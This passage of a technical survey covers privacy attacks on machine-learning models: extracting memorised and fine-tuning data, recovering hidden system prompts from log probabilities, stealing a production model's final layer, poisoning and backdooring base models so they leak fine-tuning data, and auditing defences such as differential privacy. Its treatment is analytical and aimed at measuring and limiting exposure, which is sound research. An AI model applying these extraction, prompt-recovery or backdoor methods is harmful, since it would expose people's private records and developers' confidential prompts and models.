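In two US copyright cases, judges found that training on books can be fair use and noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. In a case against OpenAI, a German court found that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study.

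Results for books are a poor guide to how exposed private records are. Popular books appear on the web many times, at least in part, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. These attackers also had the opening words and could compare the output with the real book. Someone looking for an unknown person's medical history would have no opening words and no original to check against, so they might not be able to tell a memorised record from an invented one. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new sentences about the same characters and events and reproduced no long passage of the book.

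### Data used for fine-tuning

Developers often publish a model's weights but keep the fine-tuning examples private, since good examples are expensive to produce. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such examples. They mostly used OLMo 2, whose developer publishes its training data, so they could check the output against that data.

Barbero and colleagues' attack relies on the chat template, which developers usually introduce only after pre-training. A model given just the opening of the template tends to write text resembling its fine-tuning data. People who run the weights themselves can easily do this, but a chat service fills in the template for its users. The researchers say the attack therefore doesn't directly apply to closed models, although it might be possible to imitate the template.

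Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples and compared each with the closest real example. They compared the texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings, rather than looking for identical text. They counted a sample as memorised if its similarity score was above 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings are identical. One generated maths question differed from a real one only in a few of the wrong answer choices and some minor wording. Its embedding score was 0.986, but its character-matching score was only 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9. They estimate that character matching missed at least 90% of the extractable data.

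This measure suits a competitor who wants useful training examples, but it is weaker evidence that the model memorised a particular example, because a new question of a familiar type can also score highly. The average score was 0.892 with the user part of the template and still 0.857 without it. The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold by inspecting examples.

The extracted data was useful for training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 7B base model on about 930,000 generated examples and another on the original data. The first copy scored 60.5% on a general-knowledge test, against 61.2% for the second, and did better on school maths (78.5% against 73.8%). It was much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

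They also found exact copies of questions used in reinforcement learning, which is surprising because that kind of training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce questions. The probability of the model generating some questions rose a millionfold, from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, but an attacker would still need about 100,000 attempts to get such a question once.

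#### Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

If the developer also publishes the base model, an attacker can study the difference between the two sets of weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues used this difference to choose substitute training data from a public collection. They assumed the attacker also knows some details of the training, such as the number of steps.

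The attacker looks for a set of public texts $B$ that would push the base weights $\theta_0$ towards the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$:

$$\max_B \; \Big(-\sum_{x \in B} \nabla \ell(x; \theta_0)\Big) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, with a minus sign as in ordinary training. The method adds one text at a time because trying every possible set would take too long. The fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

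Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages in this way, trained new classifiers on them, and measured the classifiers' accuracy:

| Task | Randomly chosen passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

For a 3B Llama model fine-tuned on web pages, the selected text lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 achieved with the real data.

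The attack found text that works similarly in training, but it didn't recover the private text. On a measure of distance between two collections of text, the selected news passages were 1.07 from the real data, compared with 1.11 for random passages. For the web pages, the distance barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. A competitor might find these substitutes valuable, but the method poses much less risk to someone whose private message was in the fine-tuning data.

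### What log probabilities reveal

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. Adding up the log probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the logarithm of $p_z$, so anyone who can get them for a passage of their choice can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce it. An attacker who sees only text has to generate outputs repeatedly, and at a $p_z$ of 0.1% they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

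A service may return log probabilities only for the words the model writes. These are less useful for testing a chosen passage, but they still show where the model is unusually confident, which may help an attacker tell memorised text from invented text. OpenAI also returned log probabilities for text in the user's prompt until it removed that option in 2023.

#### Hidden prompts

Chatbot developers often put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's probabilities for the next token contain a lot of information about the preceding text. They trained a second model on about two million examples to reconstruct the prompt from those probabilities. The second model recovered 27% of short test prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B's probabilities.

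This attack recovers the prompt someone typed into the model rather than the training data, so protecting the training data doesn't prevent it.

#### One layer of a commercial model

The probabilities also reveal something about the model itself. In the last step before softmax, a language model computes its logits $z$ by multiplying a table of weights $W$ by a much shorter list of internal numbers $h$:

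$$z = Wh$$

Suppose a toy model has three possible tokens but only one internal number, $h$, and its weights $W$ are (2, 1, −1). Its logits are (2, 1, −1) when $h$ is 1 and (6, 3, −3) when $h$ is 3. An outsider who collects the logits from several answers will notice that they are all multiples of the same list. From this they can work out that the model has one internal number and that its weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1, but not how large the weights are. The same kind of pattern appears in a real model with 2,048 internal numbers after slightly more than 2,048 different answers.

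Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this pattern to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, up to a similar ambiguity. The queries cost $4 for Ada and $12 for Babbage. The researchers also found the number of internal values in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed the figure. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000, but didn't try.

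Because the services didn't return complete lists of logits, Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them by combining log probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets a user make chosen tokens more or less likely. Using both made the attack about ten times cheaper than using logit bias alone. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover further layers, so the immediate harm was small.

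#### Better prompt recovery after the interface changes

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the same pattern to recover prompts more efficiently. Since a few thousand internal numbers determine all the probabilities, an attacker doesn't need the probability of every token. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 values would be enough, instead of roughly 100,000. An attacker can then use the probabilities from many successive words, and the later ones may reveal parts of the prompt that leave little trace at first.

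The table shows how often three methods exactly recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat. The attackers had trained on prompts like those in the first set of results, but not on prompts like those in the other two.

| What the attacker sees | Familiar kinds of prompt | Coding requests | Questions from a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Probabilities for one token | 23% | 8% | 7% |
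| Probabilities for 64 successive tokens | 51% | 60% | 13% |

Attacks that used probabilities for a single token did no better overall than attacks that used text, but those that used probabilities for a long series of tokens did much better. Newer models may be harder to attack. With probabilities for 32 tokens, exact recovery of coding requests fell from 57% on Llama 2 Chat to 22% on Llama 3 Instruct.

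Nazir and colleagues ran these experiments on open-weight models, but they note that in June 2025 OpenAI's interface still offered logit bias and the log probability of the most likely token. Together these are enough to work out the log probabilities of the other tokens one at a time. The changes made after the 2024 attack had therefore made this information harder to get, but had not removed access to it.

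Withholding log probabilities doesn't fully protect a prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes an attacker who sees only text and collects many answers from a service to work out its system prompt. *PTP* (2026) trains a model on reversed text so that it can predict backwards from a response towards the prompt. Developers should keep passwords and personal data out of system prompts, whatever the interface returns.

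### Turning embeddings back into text

Search services often store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that some companies treat as safer to share than the text. Morris, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered complete texts from embeddings. As with hidden prompts, the attacker recovers an input, which may never have been in any training set.

The same problem affects genetic data. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) tested services that turn DNA sequences into embeddings and found that sharing the embeddings instead of the sequences doesn't by itself prevent an attacker from recovering the sequences. The attacker needs only one decoder for each embedding model, even if the service accepts sequences of different lengths.

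Short sequences were generally easier to reconstruct. Many services average the numbers for all parts of a sequence into one list of fixed length, so a longer sequence has to fit more information into the same space. The study calls this averaging a form of obfuscation that doesn't guarantee privacy. Longer sequences are also more likely to contain a rare variant that identifies someone, so they aren't necessarily less risky just because they are harder to reconstruct.

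The attackers trained their decoders on hg38, a standard human reference genome, rather than on DNA from a varied group of people. Most human DNA is the same from person to person, so a decoder could score well by predicting the common sequence while missing the few differences that matter for privacy. To judge the risk to an individual, an evaluator would need to know how often the decoder recovers those differences.

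### What weights, base models and log probabilities add to a chat interface

A chat interface alone can be enough to extract text that a model has memorised very strongly, as the *Harry Potter* results show. Withholding the weights won't reliably protect such text, but it gives the developer more control, because they can add filters, limit queries or withdraw the model.

Access to a model's weights helps an attacker most when the model has memorised the text less strongly. With the weights, an attacker can calculate $p_z$ exactly, choose the most probable continuation at each step, and search for as long as they like without being blocked by a provider's filter. They can also use the chat template to extract fine-tuning data. There is strong evidence that text from books can be extracted, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could find a private record they didn't already know.

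Also releasing the base model makes ordinary extraction easier, because base models continue a text while chatbots tend to reply to it. Cooper and colleagues studied only base models. A competitor can use the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights to find substitute training data, but there is little evidence so far that this difference exposes the original text.

Log probabilities pose the greatest risk to hidden prompts, especially when a user can get them for many consecutive tokens and combine them with logit bias. For training text, they mainly help someone measure memorisation. Attackers may use them this way, but authors also need them to check whether a model has memorised their books. A developer could help those authors without opening the full interface to everyone, for example by scoring passages they submit and limiting the number of requests.

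## Poisoning that makes a model leak other people's data

An attacker trying to learn about a training set usually has to rely on what the model happened to memorise. If they can also add a few examples before training, they can make the model reveal more about someone else's record. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Truth Serum* with an attacker who adds poisoned examples once, before training, and then only queries the finished model.

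### One mislabelled neighbour

Adding copies of the target record doesn't work, because the model then memorises the record whether or not the original was in the training data, and the attacker can't tell whether it was there. The poison has to increase the effect that the original record has on the model.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, shows how poisoning can leak data. Suppose a clinic uses one to predict which patients will respond to a treatment. An attacker has Maria's medical details, knows that she responded, and wants to find out whether her record is in the clinic's data. Normally the classifier would answer "responds" either way, because similar patients responded too. So the attacker adds a fictional patient who is almost identical to Maria but has the label "doesn't respond", and then submits Maria's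 exact details. The classifier answers "responds" if her record is in the data, because that record is the closest match, and "doesn't respond" otherwise, because the fictional patient is then the closest. The attacker is right every time, as long as no other patient resembles Maria more closely than the fictional one.

Neural networks don't follow such a simple rule, and random variation in training blurs the result. But mislabelled copies of a target still make the correctly labelled original look like an exception, and exceptions change a model more than typical examples do. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a picture of a ship. Without poison, the model's confidence in the correct label was 99.99% to 100% when the picture was in the training data and 99.98% to 100% when it wasn't. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% when the picture was in the data and 0% to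 2.4% when it wasn't, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the picture was in the data.

### Gains in three attacks

The percentages in this table are the share of true cases the attacker found while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The last row gives the median number of guesses.

| What the attacker wants to know | Poison per target | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an image was in the training data | 8 mislabelled images | 7% | 59% |
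| Whether a person in a demographic dataset is a woman | 16 mislabelled records | 1% | 30% |
| A secret six-digit number in a text | 64 passages | 9,018 guesses | 230 guesses |

Eight images were only 0.03% of the training set, but the researchers attacked 250 images at once, which required up to 4,000 poisoned images and lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%.

Poisoning helped the attacker most with the images that were hardest to identify without it, so people can't rely on having typical records to protect them. For the hardest 5% of images, four mislabelled copies raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 43%.

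The gender result also bears on McSherry's objection that inference about a population isn't a leak. Without poison, the attack did worse than guessing from correlations in the population, so it revealed nothing extra about people in the training data. It did better than those guesses once the poison included at least four mislabelled records per target.

The extraction result depends on stronger assumptions. The attacker chose the text before the secret number, and the model was small, trained on about three million tokens. Poisoning gave this attacker 4 bits of information on average, and each bit halves the number of guesses needed. An attacker who knew the preceding text but couldn't choose it gained 1.8 bits on average.

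Poisoning can also reduce an attacker's need to know the developer's training recipe. The best membership attacks normally use surrogate models to estimate what score to expect for each image. After adding 16 mislabelled copies of each target, Tramèr and colleagues identified 43% of the training images using a single threshold for all images, compared with 0.1% without poison. Withholding the recipe therefore protects a developer less if outsiders can add training examples.

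Cryptography doesn't prevent this kind of leak either, because it hides the data during training but doesn't stop the finished model from leaking information about it. Two hospitals, for example, can use secure multi-party computation to train a joint model without showing each other their records. In a simulation with images, one party mislabelled its entire half of the data. It could then identify half of the other party's examples while wrongly flagging only 3% of examples that weren't in the training data, compared with 24% without the mislabelling.

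### Returning labels instead of scores

This attack fails if the model returns only labels. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) compared access to scores with access to labels alone on the same image collection, allowing the attacker to wrongly flag 1% of images outside the training data. Eight poisoned copies raised the share of training images found from 16.2% to 91.4% when the attacker could see scores. An existing attack that used only labels found about 1% without poison and none with it. Too much poison makes the model mislabel the target whether or not the original was in the training data, so only the scores still differ between the two cases.

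Chaudhari and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of poison for each target image. They added just enough that models trained without the image usually mislabelled it, while models trained with it were more likely to label it correctly. The attack used an average of 1.4 poisoned copies per image and 64 queries, and found 22.8% of the training images. On a similar collection with 100 classes, it found 52.5%.

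Returning only labels reduces the leak considerably but doesn't stop it. It also makes the attack harder to prepare, because the attacker has to train surrogate models on similar data to work out how much poison to add. Knowing the training recipe again helps them do this.

### Tampering with the base model

A developer whose own data is clean can still start from a poisoned model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who alters a public model's weights and uploads the result. A victim who trusts the upload fine-tunes it on private data and offers a service that returns scores. The attacker then tests whether particular records were in that data. The attacker must have those records, or very similar ones, before altering the model.

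For CLIP, the attacker makes the model's loss unusually high on the target records. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss much more on the targets it includes than on the others. For language models, the attacker instead makes the model memorise all the targets. Fine-tuning reinforces the ones it includes, and the model gradually forgets the rest.

Wen and colleagues tested this on a small language model, using personal details inserted into Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of records in the training data that the attacker correctly identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the records that were not in it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains small added tables of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

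| Victim's choice | Honest base model | Poisoned base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, full scores | 5% | 87% |
| Full fine-tuning, top five log probabilities only | 3% | 45% |
| LoRA | 2% | 33% |
| LoRA at 4-bit precision | 2% | 5% |

Each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, so the attack would probably do worse on a record that appeared once. But ordinary quality tests wouldn't reveal the tampering, since the poisoned and unpoisoned models predicted normal text equally well after full fine-tuning. The attack also identified 66% of similar records that the attacker hadn't targeted.

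A malicious provider can also recover the fine-tuning examples themselves. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the provider trains a model to repeat questions from its training data when given a secret instruction. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it produce the customer's questions. The provider needs only ordinary access to the customer's chatbot, without scores. In the most successful realistic test, the researchers recovered 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly. They recovered up to 94.9% when they knew the questions' opening words.

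The attack relies on the customer's software training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which several popular programs do by default. Training the model to predict only the answers should make the attack much weaker.

### Base models that store training examples

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, turned parts of a base model into "data traps". A trap is a unit in the network that very few inputs activate. When a fine-tuning example $x$ does activate it, training changes the unit's weights $w$ and its added constant $b$ in a way that records the example. The same change switches the unit off, so later examples can't overwrite the first. An attacker who gets the fine-tuned weights can compare them with the originals:

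$$x = \frac{w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}}{b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}}$$

The same division recovers a record from a gradient in federated learning, but here the attacker doesn't have to observe the training.

The attack requires the victim to trust the base model, fine-tune all its weights for a classification task, and let the attacker see the result. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples, including recognisable greyscale photographs and almost perfect copies of short questions. But the attacker can't choose which examples the traps catch, and the traps lowered the models' accuracy. The published results also leave out runs in which fine-tuning broke the model.

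Feng and Tramèr could recover images only from simple networks when all they could do was query the model. But they could build a backdoor for one known record that let them determine with certainty, by querying the model, whether that record was in the fine-tuning data.

More recent work applies similar methods to language models in federated learning, where participants trust a central server to supply the model. In *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the server corrupts an adapter, a small module that participants train while the rest of the model stays frozen. The adapter stores each training text in a separate unit. The server recovered 59% to 79% of the texts with similar meaning, even though encryption hid each participant's update. The server needed public text resembling the private data to set up the adapter. *MineGrad* (2026) describes another attack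 that tampers with both the base model and the LoRA modules, and calls for verifiable defences.

### Malicious training code

If the attacker supplies the training code, that code can copy the training data into the model. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents GradLock, a toolkit that looks like a convenient way to train an image classifier. Before training starts, GradLock writes randomly chosen training images into the weights of the last layers. It then prevents training from changing those weights, and the rest of the model adapts to them. Once the user publishes the model, the attacker can read out the images in less than a second.

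The recovered images were almost exact, but they were only 64 pixels wide, and the default settings left room for only about 146 images. They remained recognisable after the researchers compressed the model, removed 30% of its weights and trained it further. The attack works only if the user runs the code unchanged and publishes the weights, and the model needs large final layers. If those layers are small, accuracy could fall by more than seven percentage points, which a user might notice.

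Kim and colleagues gave the toolkit to 30 final-year software students with little experience of deep learning. Only one found the malicious code. They also report that five students tried to inspect the code and 28 ran it without examining it, which can't both be right because there were only 30 students. Professional developers might do better, but the result suggests that publishing code doesn't mean anyone will check it.

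### What differential privacy prevents

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, even if other records are poisoned. At $\varepsilon = 4$, Chaudhari and colleagues' attack found no training images when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of images from outside the training set, but this protection lowered the model's accuracy from 84.3% to 49.4%. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the attack still found 6.1% of training images.

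Developers often choose a large $\varepsilon$ because attacks on untampered models usually reveal much less than the mathematical limit allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe when the base model is untrusted. The usual proof covers a worst case in which one weight changes strongly only if a particular record is present. A tampered model can create this case, and in their tests on small image networks the leak came close to the limit. At $\varepsilon = 8$, that limit allows one record to change the probability of an outcome almost 3,000-fold.

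Differential privacy also did not stop Zhang and colleagues' extraction attack without making the model substantially less useful. Kim and colleagues assume that GradLock's users don't apply differential privacy, but adding it might not help, because the toolkit copies images directly into the weights. The usual guarantee covers only what the model learns through noisy updates.

Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler defence that caps the loss on each example, so that an unusual example changes the model less. A moderate cap made their targeted attack much weaker, but it had no effect when the attacker controlled half of the data.

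### Naming the base model

A developer who names its base model tells attackers which model to tamper with. The disclosure comes too late for them to corrupt the finished model, but if the developer plans to use the same base again, they can upload altered copies and hope the developer downloads one. The name can also help an attacker who hasn't tampered with anything, since *LoRA-Leak* (2025) describes a stronger membership attack that compares a fine-tuned model with its base.

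Withholding the base model's name does little to stop a malicious provider. Zhang and colleagues showed that a provider can plant a second backdoor that reveals which models other people have built on its model. Secrecy does more harm to customers, because if researchers discover that a base model leaks fine-tuning data, customers who don't know which base model their supplier used can't tell whether they are affected.

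Wen and colleagues recommend that providers publish checksums for their models, like the file hashes that protect image datasets. A developer can check the model it downloads against the provider's checksum, then publish the base model's name, exact version and checksum so that customers can do the same. A matching checksum shows only that the file came from the provider, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest provider.

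If a developer isn't sure that its base model or training code is safe, publishing the fine-tuned weights is riskier than naming the components. Feng and Tramèr's most powerful attack and GradLock both need those weights. Keeping the weights private and returning only labels would protect a classifier from much of this leakage. A chatbot would still be exposed to Zhang and colleagues' attack, because it has to return text and the attack needs nothing else.

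## Testing a model's exposure before release

A developer can learn some of what a release would expose by attacking the model first. They can use everything they plan to publish and, unlike most real attackers, compare the results with the training data. A successful attack proves that the model is exposed, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is safe, because the developer may have tuned the attack badly.

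### Adjusting the attack to the model

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) measured how much this matters for face recognisers. Researchers usually test inversion defences with the Plug & Play attack at its published settings. The attack searches an image generator's latent space. Smith and colleagues kept the generator and the trained classifiers and changed only the search, multiplying its step size by ten and replacing its loss.

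The loss matters because a search can stall. With the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the target person's probability $p_y$, the gradient for that person's logit $z_y$ is $p_y - 1$. This shrinks to zero as the classifier becomes confident, even if the image is still a poor likeness. One of the replacement losses has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1.05 + \frac{0.05}{C},$$

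where $C$ is the number of people the classifier can name. At full confidence this is still about −0.05, so the search keeps moving. The Plug & Play attack's own loss also avoids this stall, but defences can create other obstacles.

The defences work in different ways:

- MID penalises the model for letting its output depend on the input more than the task requires.
- BiDO penalises dependence between the input and the model's internal features, but preserves what those features reveal about the label.
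- TL-DMI starts from a model trained on other data and uses the private photographs to adjust only some of its layers.
- RoLSS removes some of the shortcuts that carry information past a network's layers.
- NegLS alters the training labels in a way that weakens the gradients an attacker follows.
- Trap-MID plants a deliberate backdoor, so that the search tends to find the trigger instead of a face.

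The table shows results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. Leakage is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the right person. The last column uses the most successful of three attacks, the standard one and two adjusted versions.

| Defence | Accuracy | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
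| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Measured leakage was between 1.16 times (BiDO) and 6.59 times (NegLS) as high under the best attack as under the standard one. Trap-MID leaked more under the best attack than an undefended model did under the standard attack. The defences still helped, since leakage under the best attack was 69% with NegLS and 97% with no defence. But a developer who had tested NegLS with only the standard attack would have expected about 10%.

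A developer has to adjust the attack to each model, because no fixed multiplier would correct the standard result. On CelebA, the same changes to the attack raised leakage from 9.2% to 30.2% for Trap-MID, but only from 34.0% to 35.9% for NegLS.

### Scoring the reconstructions

A tester also has to decide which reconstructions count as successes. The attacked model can't be used for this, because the search may have found a meaningless pattern that happens to score highly. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) therefore recommends evaluating reconstructions with a different classifier, and most later studies use one trained on the same private photographs as the attacked model.

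Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the second classifier often makes the same mistakes as the first. They collected reconstructions that didn't resemble the target person and gave them to three such classifiers, which assigned 74% to 98% of them to that person. As a control, they paired real photographs of strangers with randomly chosen names, and the classifiers chose the assigned name less than 1% of the time. A search that fools one classifier therefore tends to produce images that also fool another trained for the same task.

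Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 combinations of attack, model and data using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

| Attack | Attacked network and private data | Attacker's public images | Second classifier | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
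| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | MetFaces, faces from artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the usual score. When Ho and colleagues showed Gemini real photographs of two different people, it wrongly answered "yes" 4.4% of the time. A rate of 1.6% is therefore consistent with no real likeness, but the second classifier classified nearly three quarters of cases as successes.

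Gemini also makes mistakes. It recognised only 93.8% of genuine matches between real photographs, and it may miss more when images look artificial. That error is too small to explain a fall from 91% to 28%. The success rates quoted earlier for attacks that used labels, scores or weights mostly came from a second classifier, so they may be too high as well.

Smith and colleagues found that changing the classifier used to score reconstructions can raise or lower the measured leakage. They re-scored the same saved reconstructions with a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Measured leakage fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for an undefended model, but rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a model that had itself gone through adversarial training.

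A poorly tuned attack can understate a model's exposure, while a lenient classifier can overstate it, and a developer can't assume these errors cancel out. It would be safer to tune the attack, save the images it produces, and score them with more than one classifier. People should also compare a sample of those images, and some that the generator produced on its own, with the real photographs.

### The link with adversarial robustness

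Running many attacks takes a lot of computation, so a property that predicted their success would be useful. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, by the three researchers behind the adjusted attacks, proposes adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving the right answer when someone makes tiny changes to the input.

The idea is that classifiers use two kinds of pattern. Some are visible, such as the shape of a nose. Others help identify a person but are too faint for a human to see, and tiny changes to an image can disrupt them. A model that relies on the faint patterns is easy to fool, but an inversion attack on it can recover little visible detail. Across undefended models and models defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* predicted measured leakage from accuracy on clean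 and altered images, with a fit of 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Many defences rest on a rival explanation, that a model leaks because it retains too much information about its training images. Three experiments count against this:

- The researchers trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, which forced it to memorise every image. The attack failed to reconstruct recognisable faces.
- They removed more than 97% of each image's pixels before training. The attack still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a model of similar accuracy trained on whole images.
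- They trained five models to rely more on the faint patterns and five in the usual way. Leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%.

The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling the labels leaves the images in a class with no common appearance for the attack to find. We can therefore infer little from its failure about an attacker who wants one particular photograph. The third supports the theory more directly, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and observed the effect. Their method, AT-AT, was also the only defence whose leakage on FaceScrub did not increase under Smith and colleagues' adjusted attacks, staying at 5.8%. But it works by making a model easier to fool, and they now describe it as an experimental tool, not a practical defence.

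The original link did not seem to hold for newer defences such as NegLS. With the adjusted attacks and the adversarially trained judge, Smith and colleagues predicted leakage for defences they hadn't used to fit the formula, with a fit of 0.74, up from 0.60 under the standard test. Some of the improvement may come from the judge, which favours the same visible patterns as robust models do. The typical error was still about 16 percentage points. A developer can therefore use robustness to choose which models to attack first, but not as a substitute for the attacks.

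This link concerns attackers who have the weights. Against a label-only attacker, more stable answers can help, as Jin and colleagues found with smoothing.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Each attack tests only one method, whereas differential privacy sets a limit for every method, including those not yet invented. DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, adds two steps to ordinary training. The developer computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single example can change the weights too much. The developer then adds random noise to the combined gradient before updating the weights. The amount of noise, the number of updates and the share of the data used in each update determine the limit, $\varepsilon$.

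Suppose an attacker believes with probability $p$ that someone's record is in the training data. After seeing the model, their new belief $q$ must satisfy

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. At $\varepsilon = 1$ they can rise by a factor of 2.7, which gives a probability of at most 2.7%. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is about 2,981 and the limit is 96.8%, so the guarantee allows the attacker to become nearly certain.

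A large $\varepsilon$ can still protect against reconstruction, because the attacker has to find a whole record and not just answer yes or no. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, prove that

$$P(\text{successful reconstruction}) \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\kappa$ is the chance of success for someone who makes the best possible guess without the model. For a random six-digit number, $\kappa$ is one in a million.

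| $\varepsilon$ | Highest belief in membership, starting from 1% | Highest chance of recovering a random six-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 0.3% |

The second column of results depends on how hard the secret is to guess. For the warfarin gene that an attacker could guess correctly 36% of the time, the limit at $\varepsilon = 1$ is already 98%. A developer can't choose a sensible $\varepsilon$ without saying what they want to keep secret and how much outsiders already know.

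These figures are for pure differential privacy. DP-SGD normally gives a slightly weaker guarantee, with a second number, $\delta$, that allows a small additional probability:

$$P[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[K(D_2) \in S] + \delta.$$

Developers set $\delta$ very low, but a published $\varepsilon$ is incomplete unless they also state $\delta$ and the unit of data protected, such as one photograph, one document or one person.

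### An attacker who knows every other record

Balle and colleagues also built an attack that suits a developer's own tests. Their attacker knows the weights, the training procedure and every training record except one. Few real attackers know that much, but a developer does, and a model that withstands this attacker's best methods will also withstand attackers who know less.

For simple models such as linear regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record. When training has reached the lowest loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero:

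$$g_{\text{missing}} = -\sum_{\text{known}} g_i$$

The attacker adds up the gradients of the records they know and reverses the sign to get the missing record's gradient. If the model has an added constant, they can recover the record by division, as a server can in federated learning.

A neural network has no such formula. Balle and colleagues instead trained thousands of models, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one. They then trained another network to work out the substitute from a model's weights, and applied it to the real model. This produced close copies of individual training images from small classifiers of digits and everyday objects. The attack worked almost as well with the classifiers' logits as with their weights.

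The attack needed the random weights that training had started from. Without them it failed, even after the researchers trained five million models. A developer can reveal these weights by accident, for example by publishing training code with a fixed random seed. Someone who fine-tunes a public model reveals the starting weights by naming that model.

Differential privacy stopped the attack on digits with negligible loss of accuracy, even at values of $\varepsilon$ too large to prevent membership inference. But digits are an easy task, and larger models lose more accuracy for the same protection.

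### Planting test secrets in a language model

Developers can test a language model by planting canaries, which are made-up or set-aside secrets, in its training data and later trying to extract them. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and telephone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. Their attacker knew the text that came before each secret and could only query the finished model.

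The table shows the lowest tested number of repetitions at which the attacker recovered at least half of the secrets. "Clipping only" shortens the gradients but adds no noise.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
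| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

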